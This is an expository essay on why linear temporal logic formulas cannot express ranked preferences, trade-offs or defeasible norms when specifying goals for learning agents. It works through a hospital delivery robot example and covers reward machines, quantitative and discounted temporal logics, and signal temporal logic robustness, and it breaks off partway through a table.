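# What temporal logic leaves out of human intent: trade-offs, soft preferences and defeasible norms

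## What a temporal-logic formula tells an agent

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a process should unfold over time. It extends propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Engineers have long used it to check hardware and software, and researchers now use it to set goals for robots and other learning agents. An LTL formula divides the possible histories of a system into those that satisfy it and those that do not. Much of what people want from an agent does not fit this two-way division. They prefer better outcomes to worse ones, weigh one goal against another, and set rules that have exceptions or that still guide conduct after someone has broken them.

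Temporal logic began in philosophy in the 1950s, when Arthur Prior, who was interested in free will and divine foreknowledge, developed a logic of tenses. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, turned it into a specification language for computer programs. Earlier theories of correctness dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop. An operating system is meant to keep running, so its correctness depends on how it behaves throughout, for instance on whether it answers every request. Pnueli concentrated on two kinds of requirement, invariance (something holds throughout) and eventuality (whenever one thing happens, another follows). "Always" and "eventually" were enough to express these, and "next" and "until" joined the language later, as Vardi recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*. Pnueli's general framework also covered programs that drive robots.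 He explicitly left aside quantitative questions, such as whether a system will take ten milliseconds or ten seconds to respond.

Designers of learning agents turned to LTL because rewards are hard to write well. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, under a rule that someone has to write. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, accept that rewards control behaviour very well but argue that they are a poor way to specify it, because it is hard to write rewards that mean the same thing in every environment. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of patrolling between several points while avoiding obstacles, which is easy to state in logic but awkward to encode in rewards, where mistakes are easy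 to make. A formula is also short enough for a person to read and check. *LTL2Action* (2021) points out that software can even produce one from an instruction in ordinary English.

### Traces and operators

An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is one complete history of the agent and its world, written as a sequence of states. The formula describes states only through atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the quiet ward". The designer supplies a labelling function that lists the propositions true in each state. Anything the designer has not named, such as the noise of the wheels, does not affect whether a formula is true.

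Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine. Let c stand for "the robot is carrying medicine", d for "the robot delivers the medicine" and w for "the robot is in the quiet ward". One possible trace is {c}, {c}, {d}, followed by the empty set forever. In this trace, the robot carries the medicine at positions 0 and 1 and delivers it at position 2, and none of the three statements is true after that. The operators work on this trace as follows.

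- X φ ("next φ") is true at a position if φ is true at the following position. At the start of the trace X c is true and X d is false, while X X d is true.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at position i if ψ is true at some position j, with j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j. At the start c U d is true, because the robot carries the medicine right up to the delivery.
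- F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates "true U φ". F d is true at the start. It is false from position 3 onwards, because by then the delivery lies in the past and no other follows.
- G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ: at no point from now on does φ fail. G ¬w is true at the start, since w appears nowhere. G c is false, since the robot is no longer carrying anything at position 2.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at position 0. Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, defines the semantics this way and gives the example G(request → F grant), which is true of a trace if a grant follows every request. The order of operators matters. F G a requires a to hold without interruption from some point on, whereas G F a requires only that a keeps recurring. U and X also allow some limited counting. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular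 Objectives*, consider a self-driving car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. They write this as (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p), which requires that the car eventually visits a petrol station and never does so again from the next moment on.

Standard LTL uses infinite traces, which suited Pnueli's operating systems. A variant called LTLf uses finite traces, for tasks that end, such as a hospital shift. In both versions, a formula expresses a Boolean property, which each trace either satisfies or violates.

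### The hospital robot and its five traces

Suppose the hospital wants the robot to deliver the medicine (F d) and never enter the quiet ward (G ¬w). If the robot does enter, it should notify a nurse (n). An emergency call (e) permits entry. The hospital also prefers earlier delivery.

Five traces illustrate most of the issues. None contains an emergency call, so every entry into the ward breaks the rule.

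| Trace | What happens | F d | G ¬w | F d ∧ G ¬w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | delivers, does not enter | true | true | true |
| t2 | delivers, enters, then notifies a nurse | true | false | false |
| t3 | delivers, enters, notifies nobody | true | false | false |
| t4 | neither delivers nor enters | false | true | false |
| t5 | enters, notifies nobody, does not deliver | false | false | false |

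The obvious formula for the first two wishes is F d ∧ G ¬w. It is true on t1 and false on the other four traces, so it doesn't distinguish among those four. A hospital manager would, because in t2 the patient has the medicine and a nurse knows about the intrusion, while in t5 the robot has disturbed the ward, told nobody and left the patient without medicine. The formula also doesn't distinguish among the traces that satisfy it. If the robot stays out of the ward, the formula is true whether delivery takes three steps or three thousand, so it doesn't express the wish for speed.

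Another formula, F d ∧ G(w → F n), "deliver, and follow any entry with a notification", is true on t1 and t2 and false on the other three. It captures the value of notifying the nurse but makes t2 as good as t1, as though the ward rule merely offered a choice between staying out and notifying the nurse after entering.

### From a formula to an objective

A robot cannot act on a formula directly, since the formula is true or false of a whole history and the robot has to choose its next move. The standard remedy starts by translating the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time and keeps track of progress. For F d ∧ G ¬w, three states suffice. The automaton starts in *waiting* and moves to *done* when it reads a delivery. If it reads an entry into the ward in either state, it moves to *breached* and stays there. It accepts a trace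 if it is in *done* infinitely often, which here means that it gets there and stays. Vardi and Pierre Wolper proved in the 1980s that every LTL formula can be translated into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The automaton's size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

The second ingredient is a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The designer combines this model with the automaton in a product MDP. Each state of the product is a pair, such as "in the east corridor, *waiting*", so the agent's choices can depend on what has already happened as well as on where it is. Many automata for infinite traces are nondeterministic, meaning that they sometimes allow several next states for the same input. This fits badly with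 an MDP, where everything except the agent's choices follows fixed probabilities. Recent systems such as *DeepLTL* (2024) therefore use automata that confine the nondeterminism to a few special transitions, which the agent can treat as extra actions.

What the agent then maximises is the satisfaction probability, the chance that a trace produced by its policy satisfies the formula. (A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation.) *PlatoLTL* (2026) gives the usual definition:

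P(π ⊨ φ) = E[ 1[τ ⊨ φ] ], with the trace τ drawn from the policy π.

The inner bracket is 1 if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, and the probability is the average of these values. The objective therefore comes in degrees, but only degrees of likelihood. Suppose one policy produces t1 90% of the time and otherwise t4, where the robot stays harmlessly idle. A second policy produces t1 91% of the time and otherwise t5, the worst of the five traces. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfaction will choose the second policy. Now suppose building work leaves the quiet ward as the only route to the patient. No policy can then produce t1, so every policy scores 0 and the objective gives the robot no reason to prefer t2 to t5.

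The automaton's states capture some distinctions that its verdict loses. After t4 it is still in *waiting*, and after t5 it is in *breached*, but the acceptance rule treats both states the same. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events and outputs numerical rewards on its transitions, so it can use such distinctions to give different histories different rewards. It also has memory, unlike an ordinary reward function, which depends only on the current step.

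*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a robot that fetches coffee for an office. The machine stays in one state until the robot has the coffee, then in a second state until the robot reaches the office, when it gives a reward of 1. If the robot breaks a decoration on the way, the episode ends with no reward. Whether reaching the office earns a reward thus depends on what happened before. For the hospital, one could give 10 for the delivery, subtract 4 for an entry and give back 1 for notifying a nurse afterwards. With at most one entry, t1 to t5 then get distinct totals of 10, 7, 6, 0 and −4. The designer now has to justify those numbers, whereas the formula needed none.

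Memory matters even when the goal is Boolean. Le and colleagues consider a car that should visit the petrol station exactly once, and compare a policy that visits once and then stays away with one that never visits. If the reward depends only on the present step and the car maximises its long-run average reward, a single visit doesn't affect that average, so both policies receive the same average reward. A reward machine that records whether the car has made no visits, one or several can reward the two policies differently.

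### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that temporal logic "cannot capture" a human intention may mean any of three things, and each needs a different remedy.

The strongest claim is that no formula of the logic can express the intention. LTL does have limits of this kind. The textbook example is the condition that a proposition holds at every even position of a trace, whatever happens at the odd ones. Vardi (2008) writes out this condition in a richer logic and notes that LTL is strictly weaker than that logic. Such gaps have had practical consequences. When Vardi proposed LTL to engineers at Intel in 1997 as a language for specifying chips, they answered, according to his slides, "Not expressive enough." Yet the even-position condition is still a Boolean property, and an automaton with a handful of states can check it. A more basic limit is that a single formula can assign only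 two ranks, so it cannot express a ranking of three or more outcomes, and a richer Boolean language would not help.

A weaker claim is that expressing the intention requires several formulas and an order on them. For the hospital, we can list F d ∧ G ¬w, F d ∧ G(w → F n) and F d, in that order, and count a trace as better the more of the three it satisfies. This ranks t1 first, t2 second and t3 third, with t4 and t5 tied for last. Each formula is ordinary LTL, but none of them contains the instruction to prefer traces that satisfy more of the three, or the judgement that a delivery with a concealed intrusion (t3) is better than doing nothing (t4). A hospital that cares more about its quiet ward could reverse that judgement with a different list.

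The third claim is that the intention is expressible only after a person has done the normative reasoning and worked out what the rules jointly require in each case. The emergency exception, for example, can be written as G(w → e), "the robot is in the ward only when an emergency call is active", but the formula only records the result of that reasoning and doesn't help with it. Whoever wrote it had already decided that the permission overrides the prohibition, and that the permission lapses the moment the call ends, even if the robot is still halfway across the ward. They had also left open whether the duty to notify a nurse applies to a permitted entry.

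Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, makes this point about legal norms. He translates a small invented privacy statute into LTL in what he takes to be the natural way, and conduct that the statute forbids satisfies the resulting formulas. He adds that this refutes one formalisation and leaves open whether LTL as such could represent the case, since one could always list the lawful histories and construct formulas to fit them. He objects that "First humans have to perform the reasoning", and that checking a system against formulas derived this way is uninformative. This objection is serious if the aim is to have a machine find out whether a company complies with the law. It has less force for the hospital robot, because a person can settle the few possible cases once and the robot can follow the resulting formula on every round, until somebody changes the rules and the reasoning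 has to be redone.

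## Why one formula cannot rank three outcomes

Suppose the hospital's manager is comparing three outcomes. In t1, the robot delivers the medicine and stays out of the quiet ward. In t2, it delivers the medicine, enters the ward and then notifies a nurse. In t3, it delivers the medicine, enters the ward and notifies nobody. She prefers t1 to t2 and t2 to t3. No single LTL formula represents this preference. The argument has three premises.

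1. An LTL formula is either true or false of each trace.
2. A formula represents a preference among traces if one trace is better than another exactly when the formula is true of the first and false of the second.
3. The manager prefers t1 to t2, and t2 to t3.

The formula must be false of t2 to rank it below t1, but it must also be true of t2 to rank it above t3, which is a contradiction. The manager needs three ranks, and a formula can create at most two because it is either true or false of each outcome.

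The argument does not depend on which temporal operators the language has, so it also applies to richer logics that can express "at every even position" and to any automaton that only accepts or rejects. The second premise is the most open to dispute. One could fairly reply that a formula was only meant to describe success, and that F d ∧ G ¬w describes it well. But the formula then gives no guidance when success is impossible, as in the earlier case of the building work.

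### How many formulas a ranking takes

Several formulas together can rank three or more outcomes. Call a list of formulas nested if every trace that satisfies one of them also satisfies all the later ones. A trace can then satisfy all m formulas, all but the first, all but the first two, and so on down to none, which gives m + 1 possibilities. A ranking with k ranks therefore needs k − 1 nested formulas. The earlier list, F d ∧ G ¬w, F d ∧ G(w → F n) and F d, is nested and gives four ranks, with t4 (neither delivers nor enters) and t5 (enters, tells nobody, does not deliver) tied at the bottom. Adding F d ∨ G ¬w to the end of the list breaks the tie, because only t5 fails to satisfy it.

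Formulas that are not nested can separate more traces, because m of them can be true or false in up to 2^m combinations. The three simple formulas F d, G ¬w and G(w → F n) give each of the five traces a different combination. The designer then has to rank the combinations, and counting the true formulas is not enough. The idle robot in t4 satisfies two of the three, since it never enters the ward and so has nothing to report. The robot in t3 satisfies only one, but the manager may still prefer t3 because the patient got the medicine.

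LTL cannot express the order of the formulas, whichever list the designer uses, because a formula is true or false of one trace and "better than" compares two traces. The designer also cannot merge a nested list into one formula that keeps the ranks. The conjunction of the list is equivalent to its first formula, and the disjunction to its last.

### Satisfaction probability as a utility

Satisfaction probability can rank any number of policies, but only by how likely they are to satisfy the formula. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) treats a formula as a function that assigns 1 to some traces and 0 to the others, which is a special case of functions that can give a trace any numerical value. An agent that maximises satisfaction probability therefore maximises expected utility where every trace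 has a utility of 0 or 1.

This matters when the robot has to choose between two routes. On the first, it has an even chance of finding a side door open. If the door is open, the robot delivers without entering the ward (t1). If it is locked, the robot has to cross the ward where its radio does not work, so it notifies nobody (t3). The second route always crosses the ward but has a good signal, so the result is certain to be t2. The comparison between the routes comes out differently under each of three formulas.

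| Formula | First route (t1 or t3) | Second route (t2) | Better route | Traces it treats as equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F d ∧ G ¬w | 0.5 | 0 | first | t2 and t3 |
| F d ∧ G(w → F n) | 0.5 | 1 | second | t1 and t2 |
| F d | 1 | 1 | neither | t1, t2 and t3 |

The designer can make the robot take either route by choosing the right formula, but each formula misrepresents how the manager values the traces. Suppose she values t1 at 1, t3 at 0 and t2 at 0.8. She will take the second route here, and would switch to the first only if the door were open more than 80% of the time. A colleague who values t2 at 0.6 would switch at 60%. Under the first formula in the table, the robot prefers the first route if there is any chance that the door is open. Under the second, it prefers the second route unless the door is certain to be open, and no formula puts the switching point at 60% or 80%.

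In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among lotteries over finitely many outcomes fit some assignment of utilities exactly when they meet three conditions. First, the preferences must rank all lotteries consistently. Continuity requires that, if a first lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is better than the second and another is worse. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, never reverses or removes a preference between them. If the manager's preferences meet these conditions, each trace has a utility for her, and a single formula can match her preferences only if those utilities take at most two values.

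Some ordinary-sounding requirements cannot be expressed as utilities on traces. Subramani and colleagues consider the wish that something happen with at least a certain probability, combined with indifference to any probability above that. Suppose someone wants delivery with a probability of at least one half. A policy that always delivers is better than one that never does, so delivery must have the higher utility. But an even mixture of the two policies also reaches the threshold, so it is as good as always delivering, which is possible only if delivery and non-delivery have the same utility. This preference violates independence, and one might conclude that the person should revise it. The manager's ranking of t1, t2 and t3 violates no such condition, so her preferences are not to blame for LTL's difficulty with it.

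### Payments, thresholds and fallbacks

The reward machine described earlier gives each of the five traces a different total, so an automaton with enough memory can distinguish three ranks. The three-state automaton for F d ∧ G ¬w does not have enough, because t2, t3 and t5 all leave it in the state *breached*. The limit comes from Boolean acceptance, because even a machine that separates all five traces yields only two ranks if the designer replaces its rewards with a rule that accepts or rejects.

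Rewards also require the designer to decide how much better one trace is than another. With the earlier totals of 10, 7 and 6 for t1, t2 and t3, the first route is worth 8 on average and the second 7, so the robot takes the first route and takes a chance on the side door. If notifying a nurse earned back 3 points instead of 1, t2 would be worth 9 and the robot would choose the second route, even though the ranking of the three traces would be unchanged.

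Another way to bring in degrees is to build numbers into the atomic propositions. A designer could define "the noise is above 60 decibels" or "the robot has delivered within ten minutes" and use these statements in ordinary formulas. If the manager's wish really is a threshold, and a delivery after nine minutes is as good as one after two, a single formula captures it. If she simply wants the medicine as early as possible, each threshold adds only one more dividing line. In an eight-hour shift with one step per minute, there are 480 possible times for the first delivery, plus the case in which none happens. That makes 481 ranks and 480 nested formulas, from "delivered by minute 1" to "delivered by minute 480". Without a fixed end to the shift, the list never ends. (Quantitative logics avoid such lists by giving each trace a satisfaction value instead of true or false.)

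More detailed propositions do not help either. Subramani and colleagues allow their LTL formulas a separate proposition for every possible transition, that is, every combination of a state, an action and the next state. In a finite environment, no labelling could describe a single step in more detail. A formula can still sort outcomes into only two ranks, because the formula as a whole is either true or false.

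A planner could also fall back on weaker formulas. It would first look for a policy that satisfies F d ∧ G ¬w and, if there is none, try F d ∧ G(w → F n), then F d. This is a sensible design, but it needs an ordered list of formulas and a rule for when to move down the list. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of producing t1 and otherwise produces t5, while another is certain to produce t2. A planner that falls back only when the first formula is impossible will choose the 1% chance. To avoid this, someone has to decide how much probability of the best outcome to give up for a better chance of the second best.

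### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms, including LTL, for stating a learning agent's objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determine whether the first formalism can express everything the second can. The other formalisms include ordinary rewards, reward machines, several methods that combine multiple rewards, and arbitrary utilities on traces. The most expressive is an explicit order on all policies, which by definition can express anything.

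Their measure of expressive power is the set of policy orderings that a formalism can produce. An environment consists of finitely many states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states and a distribution over starting states. An objective ranks all the stationary policies in that environment, which are the policies that choose an action from the current state alone, possibly at random. Writing Ord_X(E) for the set of rankings that formalism X can produce in environment E, they define:

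X is at least as expressive as Y if and only if Ord_Y(E) ⊆ Ord_X(E) for every finite environment E.

One environment in which Y can produce a ranking that X cannot is therefore enough to show that X is not at least as expressive as Y. The measure is strict, but it suits the two-ranks argument, which is also about rankings.

They illustrate what LTL cannot do with an environment that has one state and three actions, A, B and C, all of which lead back to that state. The objective is to rank always choosing A above always choosing B, and always choosing B above always choosing C. LTL fails for the same reason as with the manager's traces. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current transition, can express this ranking by assigning 1 to A, 0 to B and −1 to C. The agent adds up these rewards using a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t.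 With γ = 0.9, the three policies total 10, 0 and −10. Reward machines can also express the ranking, since a reward machine with only one state is an ordinary Markov reward.

The example in the other direction has two states. In the first, the agent can stay or leave, and if it leaves it remains in the second state forever. The formula G ¬s₂ means "never be in the second state". A policy that always stays satisfies it with probability 1. A policy that leaves with probability α > 0 at each step is still in the first state after t steps with probability (1 − α)^t. However small α is, this shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the policy satisfies the formula with probability 0. The formula therefore ranks staying forever first, with every other policy tied for last.

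No discounted reward can produce this ranking. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and each step begun in the first state gives a reward of 1. Staying forever is then worth 100, leaving with probability 0.01 per step is worth about 50, and leaving with probability 0.0001 is worth about 99. The value approaches 100 as the chance of leaving shrinks, because the departure tends to come later, when discounting has left it little effect on the total. Subramani and colleagues prove that this continuity holds for every Markov reward and every reward machine with discounting. If all the policies that might leave had the same value, staying forever would therefore have that value too. The result covers reward machines, despite their memory, because they have finitely many states and so their rewards are bounded.

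Whether this counts in LTL's favour depends on the task. Under the formula, a robot with a one-in-a-million chance per step of straying into the quiet ward does no better than one that drives straight in. That may suit a catastrophe that must never happen, but it seems excessive for a hospital ward. It comes from treating the robot's working life as infinite. Over a shift of 480 steps, the chance of never entering the ward is (1 − α)^480, which changes smoothly with α and is about 95% when α is 0.0001. A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 at the end of each shift without an entry ranks the policies the same way as the formula does when applied to a single shift.

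Discounting also matters here, because a reward of 1 per step in the first state reproduces the formula's ranking exactly if it is averaged over the long run instead of discounted. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows how to translate any LTL formula into a reward machine with long-run average rewards, so that every policy that is best for the rewards is also best for the formula. This is consistent with the earlier comparison because the translation only has to preserve the best policies and may change the rest of the ranking.

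### The limits of ordinary rewards

Although one LTL formula cannot rank three outcomes, LTL can express some preferences that Markov rewards cannot. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms, starting in either with equal probability, and can mop or dust in each. Its owner wants it to do a different job in each room and does not mind which job goes where. If mopping the first room and dusting the second is better than mopping both, dusting the second room must earn more reward than mopping it. If dusting the first and mopping the second is better than dusting both, mopping the second room must earn more than dusting it. No Markov reward can meet both conditions. The LTL formula (mop → X dust) ∧ (dust → X mop) ranks these four policies correctly, since the owner's preference has only two ranks. A reward machine also ranks them correctly, because its state can record the previous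 job.

Subramani and colleagues adapt this case from David Abel and co-authors. Abel's group described tasks as sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies or rankings of traces, and found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can capture. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, extend the list to tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters as well as the average result, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. They derive exact conditions under which a single Markov reward is enough, and find that most tasks in each of these classes do not meet them.

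The restriction to stationary policies matters for the hospital robot. If the state records only the robot's current location, a stationary policy cannot make it notify a nurse because it entered the ward earlier. Either the state must include that fact or the policy must depend on history. Subramani and colleagues note that all their negative results still hold when policies may depend on history, so LTL and discounted reward machines can still each express something the other cannot, but some of their positive results no longer hold. They leave open how hard each kind of objective is to optimise, and suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

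A more lenient test would require only that the best policy rank first. LTL can pass this test in any single environment that has a deterministic best policy. The designer writes a formula requiring that, in every state, the agent take the action that the best policy takes. Only the best policy and policies that behave the same way satisfy this formula with certainty. But the designer has to know the best policy before writing the formula, and the formula may be wrong as soon as building work closes a corridor, which defeats Littman and colleagues' aim of environment-independent specifications. Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings for a practical reason, which is that training often stops short of the best policy, and until it gets there the agent needs to know which of two imperfect policies is better.

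## Degrees of satisfaction

A single formula can rank three or more outcomes if it returns a number instead of true or false. Several extensions of LTL give each trace a satisfaction value, usually between 0 and 1, with higher values for traces that satisfy the formula better. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) describes two situations in which such values help. An agent may have several ways to reach a goal, some better than others, such as different routes to a conference. Or it may be unable to reach all its goals, as when a home robot's battery will die before it can do the laundry, wash the dishes and cook dinner, and dinner matters most. The hospital robot faces both situations, because it can deliver the medicine earlier or later and may have to choose between delivering it and staying out of the quiet ward.

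### From truth values to numbers

Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman designed a logic called LTL[F], where F is a set of functions that the designer chooses, not the operator F ("eventually"). In *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, Almagor and Kupferman (2016) define the value of a formula at a position of a trace as follows.

- An atomic proposition has the value 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false.
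- ¬φ has the value 1 − x, where x is the value of φ.
- φ ∧ ψ has the smaller of the two values, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- X φ has the value of φ at the next position.
- For φ U ψ, take each position i from now on and note the smaller of two numbers: the value of ψ at i, and the lowest value of φ before i. The largest number noted is the value of φ U ψ.
- A function f from the designer's set combines the values of its parts, so f(φ, ψ) has the value f(x, y).

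F φ therefore has the highest value that φ takes from now on, and G φ has the lowest. Under the first five rules alone, every value is 0 or 1 and the logic agrees with ordinary LTL. The values in between come from the designer's functions. Two useful ones are multiplication by a constant λ and the weighted average λx + (1 − λ)y.

If the hospital gives delivery a weight of 3/4 and staying out of the ward a weight of 1/4, the formula is the weighted average ¾ F d + ¼ G ¬w. The table shows the values of this formula and a second one, explained below, on the five traces.

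| Trace | What happens | ¾ F d + ¼ G ¬w | With credit for notifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | delivers, does not enter | 1 | 1 |
| t2 | delivers, enters, then notifies a nurse | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| t3 | delivers, enters, notifies nobody | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| t4 | neither delivers nor enters | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| t5 | enters, notifies nobody, does not deliver | 0 | 0 |

The average separates four ranks, but t2 and t3 still tie because neither F d nor G ¬w includes the nurse. To break the tie, the designer can replace G ¬w with G ¬w ∨ 0.8 · G(w → F n). The new part has the value 1 if the robot stays out, 0.8 if it enters and then notifies a nurse, and 0 if it enters without notifying one. The value of t2 rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95.

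The factor of 0.8 also matches the manager's attitude to risk. She would take a chance on the side door only if it was open more than 80% of the time, and 0.95 lies 80% of the way from 0.75 to 1. A factor of 0.6 would match her colleague's attitude. The new formula corrects the earlier choice between a policy that produces t1 90% of the time and otherwise t4, and one that produces t1 91% of the time and otherwise t5. Their expected values are 0.925 and 0.91, so the robot now prefers the first policy, whose failures are harmless. If building work makes t1 impossible, the robot still has a reason to prefer t2 to t3.

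### What the numbers add to Boolean formulas

An LTL[F] formula takes only finitely many values, however many traces there are. An atomic proposition has two values. Minimum, maximum and the temporal operators only return values that their parts already have, and negation turns each value x into 1 − x. A function such as the average can create new values, but at most one for each combination of its parts' values. Almagor and Kupferman give an upper limit of 2^|φ|, where |φ| is the length of the formula.

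Because of this limit, a designer can translate "the value is at least v" back into ordinary LTL, one operator at a time. The value of φ U ψ is at least v exactly when "φ is at least v" holds until "ψ is at least v" does. For an average, only finitely many combinations of values reach v, so a disjunction can list them. The second formula in the table translates as follows.

| Value at least | Ordinary LTL formula |
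|---|---|
| 1 | F d ∧ G ¬w |
| 0.95 | F d ∧ G(w → F n) |
| 0.75 | F d |
| 0.25 | F d ∨ G ¬w |
| 0.2 | F d ∨ G(w → F n) |

The first four are the nested formulas that ranked the five traces earlier. The fifth covers a case not in those traces, where the robot enters the ward and notifies a nurse but never delivers. The designer may not have thought about this case, but the formula still gives it a value of 0.2, just below the value for staying idle.

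LTL can therefore pick out every set of traces that LTL[F] can. But LTL[F] can express a ranking and the distances between its ranks in one formula, whereas LTL needs several formulas and an order on them to express the ranking alone. A trace scores 0.2 for satisfying the last formula in the list, and a further 0.05, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 for the formulas above it, moving up the list. The expected value of a policy is thus a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying each of the five LTL formulas.

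One formula can be much shorter than an equivalent list. For example, averaging ten unrelated requirements with weights proportional to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 gives each combination of satisfied requirements its own value. This makes 1,024 ranks, for which a nested list would need 1,023 formulas. The shorter formula does not make the computation smaller, because the number of states in the automaton that recognises traces with a value in a given range can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

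### The worst trace or the average trace

A policy can produce traces with different values, so the designer also has to decide how to judge the policy as a whole. Almagor and Kupferman illustrate the choice with an electric car that can replace its battery only at charging stations, which appear at random during a journey of k steps. Early replacement is wasteful, so replacing the battery at step t has value t/k. Passing stations without ever replacing it has value 0.

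To be sure of a positive value, the car has to use the first station it meets, since there may not be another. This guarantees a value of only 1/k, and the expected value tends to 0 as journeys get longer. A car that ignores stations in the first half of the journey and then uses the next one it meets has an expected value that tends to 1/2, but it risks finding no station in the second half and ending with 0. On a journey of 100 steps with a 10% chance of a station at each step, the first strategy has an expected value of about 0.1 and the second about 0.6.

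A designer can also combine the two standards by maximising the expected value among policies whose value is at least some threshold with probability 1. With a threshold of 0.75, for instance, the hospital robot would have to deliver with probability 1 and then do as well as it could on the ward rule. Almagor and Kupferman show how to construct the best controller with or without such a threshold. Both constructions take time at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula, the same bound as for constructing a controller from an ordinary LTL formula.

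### Making delay count

The battery formula has a separate factor for each of the k steps, so it only works for journeys of a known length. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) removes this restriction by adding versions of "until", "eventually" and "always" that take account of delay. Each uses a discounting function η, which falls at every step and tends to 0. With η(i) = 0.9^i, the formula F_η d has the value 0.9^i if the robot first delivers at position i. Delivery at position 3 gives 0.729, at position 10 about 0.35, and no delivery gives 0. Each delivery position has its own value, so there is no fixed number of levels and the designer doesn't need to know when the shift ends.

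The factor still has to suit the task. With 0.9, a delivery after 3,000 steps has a value of almost 0. With 0.999, its value is about 0.05, and that of a delivery after three steps is about 0.997. Unlike discounted rewards, these values do not add up over time, so a second delivery does not raise the total. For "always", the value increases with delay. G_η ¬w has the value 1 − 0.9^i if the robot first enters the ward at position i, so a late intrusion counts as less serious than an early one. A hospital that disagrees can use the ordinary G for the ward rule, since the logic contains both versions.

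Discounting can express properties that LTL[F] cannot. Suppose p means that the robot visits the pharmacy. At each moment, F_η p gives a value that falls towards 0 as the wait for the next visit grows, and G takes the infimum of these values. The value of G F_η p is therefore above 0 exactly when the waits have a fixed upper bound. If the waits last 1 step, then 2, then 3 and so on, the robot always returns to the pharmacy, so G F p is true, but the value of G F_η p is 0. Almagor and colleagues point out that no finite automaton can recognise the traces with a positive value, so no LTL formula can describe them either.

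Although such a formula can take infinitely many values, an algorithm can decide whether every trace of a finite system model reaches a given threshold. This is possible because discounting eventually makes the effect of later events too small to matter. For a threshold of 0.5 and a factor of 0.9, F_η d reaches the threshold only if the robot delivers by position 6, so the algorithm can ignore later deliveries. With exponential discounting, where η(i) = λ^i for a constant λ, the problem is in the same complexity class as for ordinary LTL. Multiplying parts of a formula by constants doesn't change this.

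Averages do. Almagor and colleagues prove that once a formula can contain the average of two parts, no algorithm answers the threshold question correctly in every case, even with a single discounting function. The proof uses the average to compare two durations. Suppose the robot waits for i steps and then drives for j steps. One discounted formula has the value η(i) and another has η(j). The designer averages each of them with the negation of the other, and takes the smaller result:

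½ − ½ |η(i) − η(j)|

This equals ½ if the two durations are the same and is lower if they differ. A formula that can compare counts of any size can check every step of a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose only memory is two counters. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop.

The obvious formula for the hospital, ¾ F_η d + ¼ G ¬w, belongs to this undecidable logic, since averaging F_η d with the average of F_η d and G ¬w gives the weights 3/4 and 1/4. The theorem only rules out a method that works for every formula, so this one may still be easy to check.

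Tolerating small errors also avoids the problem. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (Nakagawa and Hasuo, 2014) gives an algorithm that finds a path through a system and guarantees that the path's value is within a chosen margin of the best possible. The algorithm can ignore events beyond a certain point because they cannot change the value by more than the margin. It also works when formulas contain averages, such as a 50–50 trade-off between reaching one event as soon as possible and avoiding another for as long as possible. Some margin is necessary because there may be no best path. If a robot should recharge at some point but as late as possible, waiting one more step always improves the value, but never recharging gives a value of 0. The algorithm covers systems without probabilities, and the paper's experiments suggest that averages add substantially to its running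 time.

### Margins and the worst moment

Signal temporal logic applies similar ideas to measurements such as speed, distance or noise, and lets designers attach time limits to the temporal operators. Its basic statements are inequalities, so a noise limit of 60 decibels becomes 60 − noise ≥ 0. The robustness of this statement is the value of the left side, which is 5 when the noise is 55 decibels and −5 when it is 65. Negation reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of the two values, "always" takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" takes the highest. A trace satisfies the formula if the robustness is positive and violates it if the robustness is negative, and the size of the number is the margin. Engineers find this margin useful when sensors are noisy or models are imperfect.

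The minimum can be misleading because it depends only on the worst moment. Suppose the ward's noise should always stay at or below 60 decibels, and compare four nights.

| Night | Noise in the ward | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 dB, except for one minute at 59 dB | 1 |
| B | 59 dB all night | 1 |
| C | 40 dB, except for one minute at 65 dB | −5 |
| D | 64 dB all night | −4 |

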